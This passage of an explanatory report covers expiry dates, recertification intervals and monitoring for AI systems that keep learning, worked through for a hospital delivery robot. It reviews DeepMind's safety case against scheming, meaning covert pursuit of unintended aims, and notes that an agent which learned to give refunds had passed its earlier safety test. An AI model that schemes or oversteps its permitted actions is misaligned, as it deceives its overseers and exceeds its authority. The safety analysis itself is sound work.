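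A developer can also withdraw permission without waiting for a scheduled review. In 2026 OpenAI withdrew a model designed for long-running tasks from internal use, then restored it on the condition that it be monitored. NIST's framework for government computers would allow such a condition after a triggering event. But OpenAI both developed the model and decided whether its staff could use it, whereas a hospital that suspends a delivery robot can reach a different conclusion from the manufacturer's.

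### A safety case with no stated end

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of its leading models. The company argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developer did not intend. To cause such harm, the model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human, and tests suggested that it lacked these abilities.

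Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that reviewers of any safety case obtain a justification for how long it remains valid. They also conclude that DeepMind's safety case should have explained what behaviour would make it invalid. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months examining the case with methods from safety engineering.

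DeepMind expected the case to hold for the near future. The model's documentation also described alert thresholds, set below the capability level the company considers dangerous. If a model stays below the alert threshold, the company assumes that no model it develops before the next regular test will reach the dangerous level. The gap between the two levels is a safety margin, much like the scatter factor for a wing.

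Barrett and colleagues object that the developer is working to close this gap. A model that understands its situation can carry out longer tasks with less help. Planning, creativity and an understanding of what other people know also make it more useful, but all three could help it deceive. A wing manufacturer does not try to make its metal crack sooner, but an AI company may try to improve the abilities that its safety case relies on the model lacking. The margin therefore lasts only as long as those abilities grow more slowly than the company assumed.

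The reviewers recommend that a safety case remain in use throughout a system's life and define at least:

- the events that require a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in test results or a wider deployment;
- the monitoring that feeds incidents and unusual behaviour back into the estimate of risk;
- the conditions under which the case ceases to be valid.

All three would help someone choose a number of months, though none of them is one itself. A developer that tracked test results against the alert threshold could estimate when a successor would reach it and schedule the next assessment well before then.

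Other gaps in the case make it harder to judge how long it stays valid. The reviewers could not tell whether it covered only the model or also the tools and long-term memory that an agent might use, and it contained no explanation of what would happen when the model changed. "Internal deployment" might have meant one laboratory or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. If the system and its use are not specified, nobody can determine when either has changed enough to invalidate the case.

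The evidence was also limited at the start. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model lacked human-level stealth on the chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in deployment. Weak initial evidence cannot justify a long authorisation period, however slowly the model changes.

Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind, which may hold relevant unpublished documents. They were unsure whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it as research, in which case no permission depended on it. They regard the shortcomings as typical of the field rather than specific to DeepMind.

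Their review also shows that the interval has a practical lower limit. The review took three months, as long as one of the calendar intervals in DeepMind's 2024 framework. At that pace, an outside review that began after one round of tests would end when the next was due, and its findings might describe a model the company had already replaced.

### Assurance that lapses when the system changes

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors with access to confidential information examine AI companies. It warns that parts of an audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Several of its authors work for organisations that assess AI systems and so have an interest in more auditing, but this does not weaken the warning.

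Checks would be more frequent for things that change faster. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as management and safety culture, perhaps once or twice a year. A training run, a new release or a serious incident would prompt a separate review. Software would continuously monitor whatever can change from day to day, including a model's behaviour and settings.

Each certification would state the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety settings and means of access. It would either expire after a set period or drop automatically to a lower level of assurance when one of those conditions changed materially. For the delivery robot, replacing the person detector might lower the level until an auditor had examined the new detector.

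A lower level means that others can rely less on the audit. Unlike an expired authorisation, it does not stop the system from running unless a law, a contract or an insurer makes permission depend on the level. This could be an advantage in a hospital, where stopping every robot at once might delay medicines, but a lower level would do little good if nobody had to respond to it.

The proposal has four levels of assurance, and a higher level requires more access and more work.

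| Level | Duration of the audit | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Several months | $1 million or more |
| 3 and 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

Automatic downgrading belongs to level 3, which Brundage and colleagues think might become feasible in early 2027 if investment begins soon. Until then, auditors would have to rely more on separate audits, which limits how frequent they can be. If a level 2 audit took four months, auditing every six months would leave only two months between audits and cost at least $2 million a year.

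The paper acknowledges that nobody has agreed how large a change should require recertification. Financial auditors have established thresholds for what counts as material, but small adjustments to an AI system can change its behaviour in ways that are subtle or build up gradually. If every adjustment lowered the level, people would soon ignore the warning, so the paper cautions auditors against overreacting. If only major releases lowered it, a series of small updates could carry the system far from the version the auditors examined.

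*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) is a single-author blueprint in which each certificate would authorise one deployment and contain a machine-readable expiry date. A hospital's systems could then check whether a robot was still authorised. This would make an expiry date easier to enforce, but the paper leaves open how to choose a date that suits the system.

### Where the lengths come from

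None of the time limits in these rules and frameworks is based on a measured rate at which AI systems become less safe. Article 44 gives no reason for its four- and five-year limits, and the 2026 amendments explain only the later start. The drafting history suggests a compromise. The Commission proposed five years for all certificates in 2021, Parliament asked for four in 2023, and the final law uses four for one annex and five for the other. Five years is also a common period in EU legislation. The amendments give the Commission certain powers for five years, but unlike certificates, these powers renew automatically unless Parliament or the member states object.

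The three-year limit for vehicle cybersecurity matches the usual term of management-system certificates, including those for information security. That may be a sensible interval for checking whether a company still follows its procedures, but it is not evidence of how quickly a learned driving system loses accuracy as roads change. The six-month and yearly deadlines for developers are likewise convenient calendar periods.

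Brundage and colleagues come closest to a principle for setting the length of a time limit, because they propose that it depend on how fast things change. They give once or twice a year as an example for slow-moving matters, but do not derive that frequency from measured rates of change.

A fourfold increase in effective compute is a more informative trigger than a date because developers can measure effective compute. For the increase to be a measured basis for a safety limit, someone would also have to show how much dangerous capabilities rise with each fourfold increase. Anthropic's 2024 policy used six months of calendar time for improvements made after the main training, and acknowledged that the company did not yet have a metric for their effect.

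The four- and five-year terms in Article 44 are only maximums. If a notified body had better measurements of how quickly a particular system deteriorates, it could issue a certificate for one year or six months without new legislation.

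## Designing a time limit for a system that keeps learning

To choose a term of one year or six months on safety grounds, a notified body would have to turn a rate of deterioration into a number of hours. For a system that keeps learning, it would also need reasons to believe that a time limit can control the risk at all. The argument that it can has five premises:

1. Between assessments, the system gets worse by no more than a known amount.
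2. The assessment detects any deterioration that matters.
3. Someone can return the system to a known good state.
4. The system cannot go on working past the limit.
5. A safe fallback (a person, a simpler system or a safe state) can take over its work.

If the delivery robot meets all five conditions, someone examines it before it becomes more dangerous than the hospital permits, and stopping it does no harm.

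### Testing the premises on the robot

Suppose the manufacturer freezes the robot's person detector but lets its memory of routes grow. The detector's miss rate, the share of people in the robot's path whom it fails to detect, can then change only if the hospital changes. deVadoss proves a bound on how much a system's overall failure rate can change when the mix of situations it meets differs from the mix the company declared, and the same bound applies when the mix changes over time. The rate changes by at most the share of encounters that have moved to a different situation, multiplied by the gap between the worst and best failure rates. If the detector misses 0.2% of people in daylight and 4.2% in dim corridors, moving a tenth of its encounters into dim corridors adds at most 0.4 percentage points. The bound doesn't cover a kind of floor that nobody has tested, and the route memory has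 no such bound unless the designers build one in.

The staff can also change how the system operates. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) describes "practical drift", in which operators gradually relax safety measures to get more work done. They see no accidents, so they carry on, and the system ends up running at a higher risk than anyone approved. Hospital staff might raise the robot's speed limit in one corridor to deliver lunch on time, and later do the same in others.

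The detector's miss rate depends partly on encounters the tests leave out. Suppose 0.5% of the robot's encounters are of a kind found in neither the staged scenes nor the sample of real operation. In the worst case, the detector misses everyone in them, which adds 0.5 percentage points to the miss rate however well it does elsewhere. The assessor also has to test the robot with the memory it uses on the wards.

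A technician can restore the robot's files exactly, but not the old lighting or the nurses' old habits. If new lighting caused the problem, the hospital must keep the robot out of those corridors until a better version passes.

The limit itself is easier to enforce, because an hour counter in protected hardware can cut power to the wheels. Porters with trolleys then take over, which is safe only if enough of them are on duty.

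### The drift limit

Let p be the highest miss rate the hospital permits, U the upper bound that the last assessment certified, and r the fastest credible rise in the miss rate per operating hour. After t hours the miss rate is at most U + rt, so it stays within the permitted level if

interval ≤ (p − U) ÷ r.

Suppose the hospital permits a miss rate of 1%, the assessment certified 0.6%, and the rate rises by at most one in a million per operating hour, or 0.2 percentage points in a 2,000-hour year. The drift limit is then (0.010 − 0.006) ÷ 0.000001 = 4,000 hours, or two years of operation. These figures, like the others for the robot, are illustrative.

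A longer test lowers U and so lengthens the interval. The table assumes 95% confidence and a test in which the detector misses nobody.

| Trials without a miss | Certified upper bound | Drift limit |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1.0% | About 30 hours |
| 373 | 0.8% | 2,000 hours |
| 498 | 0.6% | 4,000 hours |
| 748 | 0.4% | 6,000 hours |
| 1,497 | 0.2% | 8,000 hours |

The 299-trial test is just long enough to certify the detector today, but it leaves almost no margin for the detector to get worse. The interval cannot exceed 10,000 hours however long the test is, because a detector that started with no misses could reach a 1% miss rate by then.

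People who calibrate instruments have long reasoned this way. NIST's *Assignment and Adjustment of Calibration Intervals for Laboratory Standards* (2019) describes periodic recalibration as a way to detect growing uncertainty, reset values and keep errors within bounds. When American reactors moved to a 24-month fuel cycle, owners wanted to calibrate safety instruments less often than every 18 months. The NRC's *Changes in Technical Specification Surveillance Intervals to Accommodate a 24-Month Fuel Cycle* (1991) required them to account for the extra drift, because the readings that trigger safety systems included an allowance for drift. *Improved instrument setpoints for extended surveillance intervals* reports that Southern California Edison did this analysis for four systems, found that 24 months would be safe for three and was still evaluating the fourth.

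The hardest figure to obtain is r. *Calculating Interval Uncertainties for Calibration Standards That Drift with Time* (Delker, Solomon and Auden) estimates an instrument's drift by fitting a line to its past measurements. The robot's manufacturer could test the detector on its first day and after 2,000 hours, but small changes in a low miss rate are hard to measure. Suppose the detector misses 0.5% of people both times. To be 95% sure that the miss rate is rising no faster than one in a million per hour, the manufacturer would need about 6,700 trials on each occasion. Waiting 4,000 hours would reduce this to about 1,700, but by then the robot would have reached its limit. Using the same scenes both times would also reduce the number, as long as the robot had not learned them.

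### When the change is sudden

The formula assumes gradual change. Suppose building work in the first week raises the miss rate from 0.6% to 5%. The robot now exceeds the permitted 1%, and could work for almost another 4,000 hours before its next assessment. The assessment interval limits how long such a fault lasts but cannot prevent it. If the change comes at a random time, the fault lasts for half the interval on average. If the robot meets ten people an hour, a 4,000-hour interval allows about 880 extra misses on average and a 500-hour interval about 110. A laser scanner or an alert nurse would prevent most of these from becoming collisions.

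Sudden changes are fairly common. Instacart's model lost a third of its accuracy within a month, and the customer-service agent that learned to give refunds had passed its previous safety test. Srivastava and Sah (2026) concede in *The AI Evaluability Gap* that the evidence behind an approval often loses its value abruptly.

Continuous monitoring can find a large change long before the expiry date, but may miss a small one. In a simulation by deVadoss, a system's failure rate rose from 2% to a higher level halfway through 2,000 tasks. When it rose to 20%, the monitor raised an alarm in every run, after 55 tasks on average. When it rose to 8%, the monitor did so in only 45% of runs, after 490 tasks on average. In the other 55%, the faulty system would keep running until its authorisation expired. The simulated monitor also received the result of each task immediately, whereas a robot that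 drives past someone it has not detected gets no signal that it failed.

### Choosing how fast the robot may drift

Designers can lower r by restricting how the system learns. With gated updates, only changes in the hospital and its staff can make the software less suitable between releases, but useful corrections must wait for the next release. In the navy's digit classifier, newly trained weights had to meet the performance standards before they could replace the old ones. Goodman and colleagues also required that the old weights be failing those standards, unless the operator had chosen to maximise performance, in which case the new weights only had to do better than the old ones. Replacing weights only when the old ones fail means fewer changes to assess, but it also forgoes improvements to a classifier that is already adequate.

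A manufacturer can also cap the total change since the last full assessment. With a margin of 0.4 points and a cap of 0.05 points per monthly release, eight releases could use up the margin. A cap this small is hard to check because confirming that a release is no more than 0.05 points worse takes about 108,000 trials on each version. A cap on changes to the weights would be easier to check, but a small change in weights can have a large effect on behaviour.

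The design can cap how far the memory changes the robot's behaviour. The control software might use the memory to select only from approved corridors, and allow it to increase the robot's distance from people but never reduce it below one metre. The robot could then never learn to cut the corner by the linen store, but it would also lose some harmless shortcuts.

Freezing the components whose failure would be most dangerous, such as the person detector and the emergency stop, limits learning to the rest of the system. However, a frozen detector cannot adapt to a new floor. The rate r therefore includes both the damage that learning causes and the changes in the hospital that the system has not learned. If the hospital changes slowly enough for retraining to keep up, a detector with frequent, well-tested updates may have a lower r than a frozen one.

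### A worked schedule for twelve robots

Suppose a hospital runs 12 robots with the same frozen detector but separate, capped memories. Their authorisation schedule combines a hard expiry date with earlier triggers, partial resets and staggered assessments. The figures are illustrative.

| Measure | When it applies | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to move | Renewed every 8 hours, valid for 24 | Wheels lose power if it runs out |
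| Restart at the charging point | Weekly | Clears the context |
| Memory reset | Every 1,000 hours | Removes habits and reloads checked facts |
| Trigger: the safety monitor intervenes four times within 100 hours | Immediately | Robot works only under supervision |
| Trigger: the detector's file has changed | Immediately | Robot stops |
| Trigger: building work | Immediately | Robot avoids the area until it passes a test there |
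| Recertification | After 1,000 hours, then 2,000, then every 4,000 | Permission ends unless the robot passes |

Two calculations set the recertification terms. After 1,000 supervised hours without an accident, the record supports terms of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000 and then 8,000 hours. The drift limit caps the terms at 4,000 hours, because a long safe record does not show that the detector will suit the hospital in three years. Each term also has a calendar limit of six months, one year or two years. Otherwise the spare robot, which runs only 200 hours a year, could keep a 4,000-hour permission for 20 years.

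Each assessment determines the length of the next term. If the test shows only that the miss rate is no higher than 0.8%, the robot gets 2,000 hours instead of 4,000. A new detector release restarts the series unless the manufacturer can justify reusing part of the old record. The hospital books each assessment for the last quarter of the term so that a late assessor does not stop the robot.

Triggers need thresholds. Denney and Pai define a safety indicator as a quantity to measure, a threshold, and the time or number of events over which to measure it. For an aircraft that taxies automatically, one indicator sets a limit of one departure from the side of the runway per million taxi operations. Collecting enough evidence to check that limit would take an operator too long, so they also propose indicators for individual safeguards, such as how often the aircraft fails to disengage its vision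 system when it should. The robot's safety monitor can provide the same kind of early evidence.

Suppose the monitor normally intervenes ten times a year on each robot. With a threshold of three interventions in a 100-hour block, the fleet would have three or four false alarms a year, and with a threshold of four, about one every two and a half years. A robot that had learned to hurry and needed 500 interventions a year would still reach the threshold of four within a day or two.

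Once every robot is on a two-year term, the hospital can assess one every two months. A weakness in the detector they share then waits at most two months for a test, instead of up to two years. A fault in one robot's memory still has to wait for that robot's own assessment or its next memory reset. Nuclear plants stagger tests of duplicate equipment similarly. Edwin I. Hatch Nuclear Plant's *Request to Revise Technical Specifications* proposes that certain tests required every 92 days instead be required every 92 days "on a staggered test basis", which means staff test one of several duplicate channels in each period. Each channel waits longer between tests, but one of them is always due soon.

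### Permissions that lapse unless renewed

In this schedule, the robot's motor controller enforces the time limit, because an expiry date in a file does not stop a robot. A hospital server issues a signed permission that is valid for 24 hours, and the controller checks it before supplying power. The server renews the permission every eight hours unless a trigger has occurred or the robot's certificate has expired. The learned software must not be able to issue a permission or set back the controller's clock.

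Designers of AI agents in offices have proposed the same mechanism. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes expiry times among the conditions people can attach when delegating authority to an agent. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, extends the mechanism to chains of delegation. An agent may do only what everyone above it in the chain may do, and only with permissions that have not expired. If the hospital authorises a scheduling program and the program directs the robots, the robots lose their authority when the program does. The design also blocks an action unless every required check approves it.

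If robots are blocked by default, a network failure could stop all of them. A 24-hour permission renewed every eight hours lets a robot keep working through an outage of up to 16 hours. But if the hospital withdraws permission by refusing to renew it, the robot could keep going for up to 24 hours, so serious triggers also need a direct stop command.

A valid permission does not show that the robot is still competent. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent may hold a valid token, a digital proof of permission, and still lack the authority for a particular request. The token can also be valid when the tests behind it are years out of date. Tallam states that the architecture governs what an agent may do, not how its model behaves.

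The hospital therefore has to keep two dates, one for when the robot's access expires and one for when the evidence supporting its use expires. If access expires, perhaps because a network failure prevented renewal, a new permission restores it. Once the evidence expires, the robot needs a new assessment. The server should never issue a permission that outlasts the evidence, because otherwise it could renew a robot's access three times a day for years after anyone last tested the robot.

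### Expiry in mid-task

The robot's permission may expire while it is in a lift with a load of medicines. If the expiry is scheduled, the hospital can avoid this by not assigning tasks that the robot might not finish in time. For example, if the longest delivery takes 15 minutes, the robot accepts no new work in the 20 minutes before expiry.

A trigger gives no such warning. Eide and Holt propose a fixed sequence for every exception. The robot secures what it is holding, announces its status, withdraws to a safe position, notifies the responsible person and waits for help. If a robot recovers by luck without following the sequence, the episode counts against it.

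Withdrawing to a safe position requires the robot to move, which is dangerous if doubt about its detector triggered the withdrawal. The robot needs a retreat mode that does not use the detector, such as crawling to the nearest marked bay under the control of a laser scanner. The assessor should examine this mode separately, and its permission must last longer than permission for normal work. If the scanner is also in doubt, the robot has to stop where it is and call for someone to push it aside.

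A system can lose some of its permissions and still work. Under Eide and Holt's scheme, a robot that fails its continuing conditions automatically drops one level of autonomy. A robot that must work under supervision can still deliver medicines if a porter has time to walk beside it. A minor injury or near miss suspends the robot's authorisation, and an injury that needs treatment revokes it.

### When withdrawal does more harm than good

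The fallback has risks and costs of its own. Let p₁ be the system's failure rate after it deteriorates, p_f the fallback's failure rate, and f the cost of using the fallback for one task, measured in failures. Over T tasks, withdrawing the system avoids (p₁ − p_f)T failures and costs fT. deVadoss concludes that withdrawal pays only if

f < p₁ − p_f.

In the simulation where the failure rate jumped to 20%, the fallback failed on 1% of tasks, so withdrawing the system was worthwhile only if the fallback cost less than 0.19 per task. Withdrawing on an alarm cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. Total loss fell from 220 to 182 when the fallback cost 0.15 per task, but rose to 229 when it cost 0.20. An authority that counted only failures would have seen the same improvement in both cases, so deVadoss would make companies disclose the fallback's cost and record how often they use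 it.

Suppose the hospital's robots have deteriorated and injure ten people per 100,000 deliveries, while porters injure two. Replacing the robots with porters would prevent eight injuries. But if the porters are so busy that 1% of deliveries arrive late, and one late delivery in 100 harms a patient, the change would also harm ten patients. Assuming the two kinds of harm are equally serious, the hospital should keep the robots working under tighter limits until it has more porters.

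Withdrawal on an expiry date is harder to justify than withdrawal after a trigger, because nobody has yet found anything wrong. If only one robot in 20 has deteriorated by its expiry date, stopping all of them prevents a twentieth as much harm per delivery as stopping robots that have all deteriorated, but makes as many medicines late. This is another reason to finish the assessment before the date arrives, and to stagger the dates so that the whole fleet never expires at once. A weakness in the shared detector could still stop all 12 robots together, so the hospital should decide beforehand which deliveries the porters will make first.

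The staff who serve as the fallback can also lose their skills. Srivastava and Sah warn that underwriters who rely on a recommendation program for ten years stop maintaining the independent judgement that people once used to evaluate it. Porters who never carry medicines may forget which wards need them by a certain hour. One day a month without robots would keep the porters in practice and show how many late deliveries to expect without them.

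### Which proposals have been tested

Several proposals from 2026 contain parts of such a scheme. Srivastava and Sah would base the recertification interval on how fast evidence loses its value. Their example formula multiplies the initial confidence in a decision by e^(−λt), where t is the time since the assessment and λ is a decay rate, not a failure rate. If confidence starts at 95%, the decision requires 90%, and λ is 0.05 a year, the system needs a new assessment after about 13 months. They call the formula illustrative and give no measured value for λ. The formula also lets confidence fall to zero, but by their own reasoning it should fall only to the level justified without any evidence.

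Eide and Holt would have a robot earn its status through performance. A robot like the hospital's could need at most one human intervention during its 400 supervised hours, or 0.25 per 100 hours. Those hours provide too little evidence to separate good robots from mediocre ones, because a robot that needs help at twice the permitted rate would still have a 41% chance of passing. Continued monitoring would correct some of these errors, but it could miss a fault that seldom leads to an intervention.

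deVadoss would require a company to declare in advance the number of tasks for which its claim holds, along with the exact configuration, the expected mix of situations and the fallback. Continuing past the declared number without a new audit could then count as a breach of a legal duty. The paper does not calculate how many tasks to declare, which a drift limit could supply. It does address the temptation to declare an easy mix of situations. In 500 simulated deployments without a penalty for misdeclaring, the honest declaration was the company's best choice in only 2%. With a strong penalty it was the best choice in 88%.

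| Proposal | What ends permission | Tests so far |
|---|---|---|
| Srivastava and Sah | Confidence falls below a threshold | None of the decay formula |
| Eide and Holt | Performance falls or an incident occurs | None of the thresholds |
| deVadoss | Declared horizon, alarm or changed configuration | Simulations with invented data |
| Tallam | Permission expires | Core software, but not a complete system |

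Tallam's software passed on authority correctly in every trial and took less than ten microseconds per decision, so enforcing an expiry date has more experimental support than choosing one. In 2023, Goodman and colleagues addressed a problem similar to choosing an expiry date. Their design included a "predictor" to generate likely future data and simulate the system's performance on them, and a "certifier" to use the results to judge when the system was likely to fail. They tested the monitoring and retraining but left the predictor and certifier for later work.

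A manufacturer could test the drift limit by estimating r from robots in some hospitals, calculating an interval, and letting robots in other hospitals run to the end of it under close supervision. If their miss rates were still below 1%, that would be initial evidence for the estimate. If a few robots' miss rates had jumped well above 1% while the rest had barely changed, the manufacturer would need better triggers more than a shorter interval.
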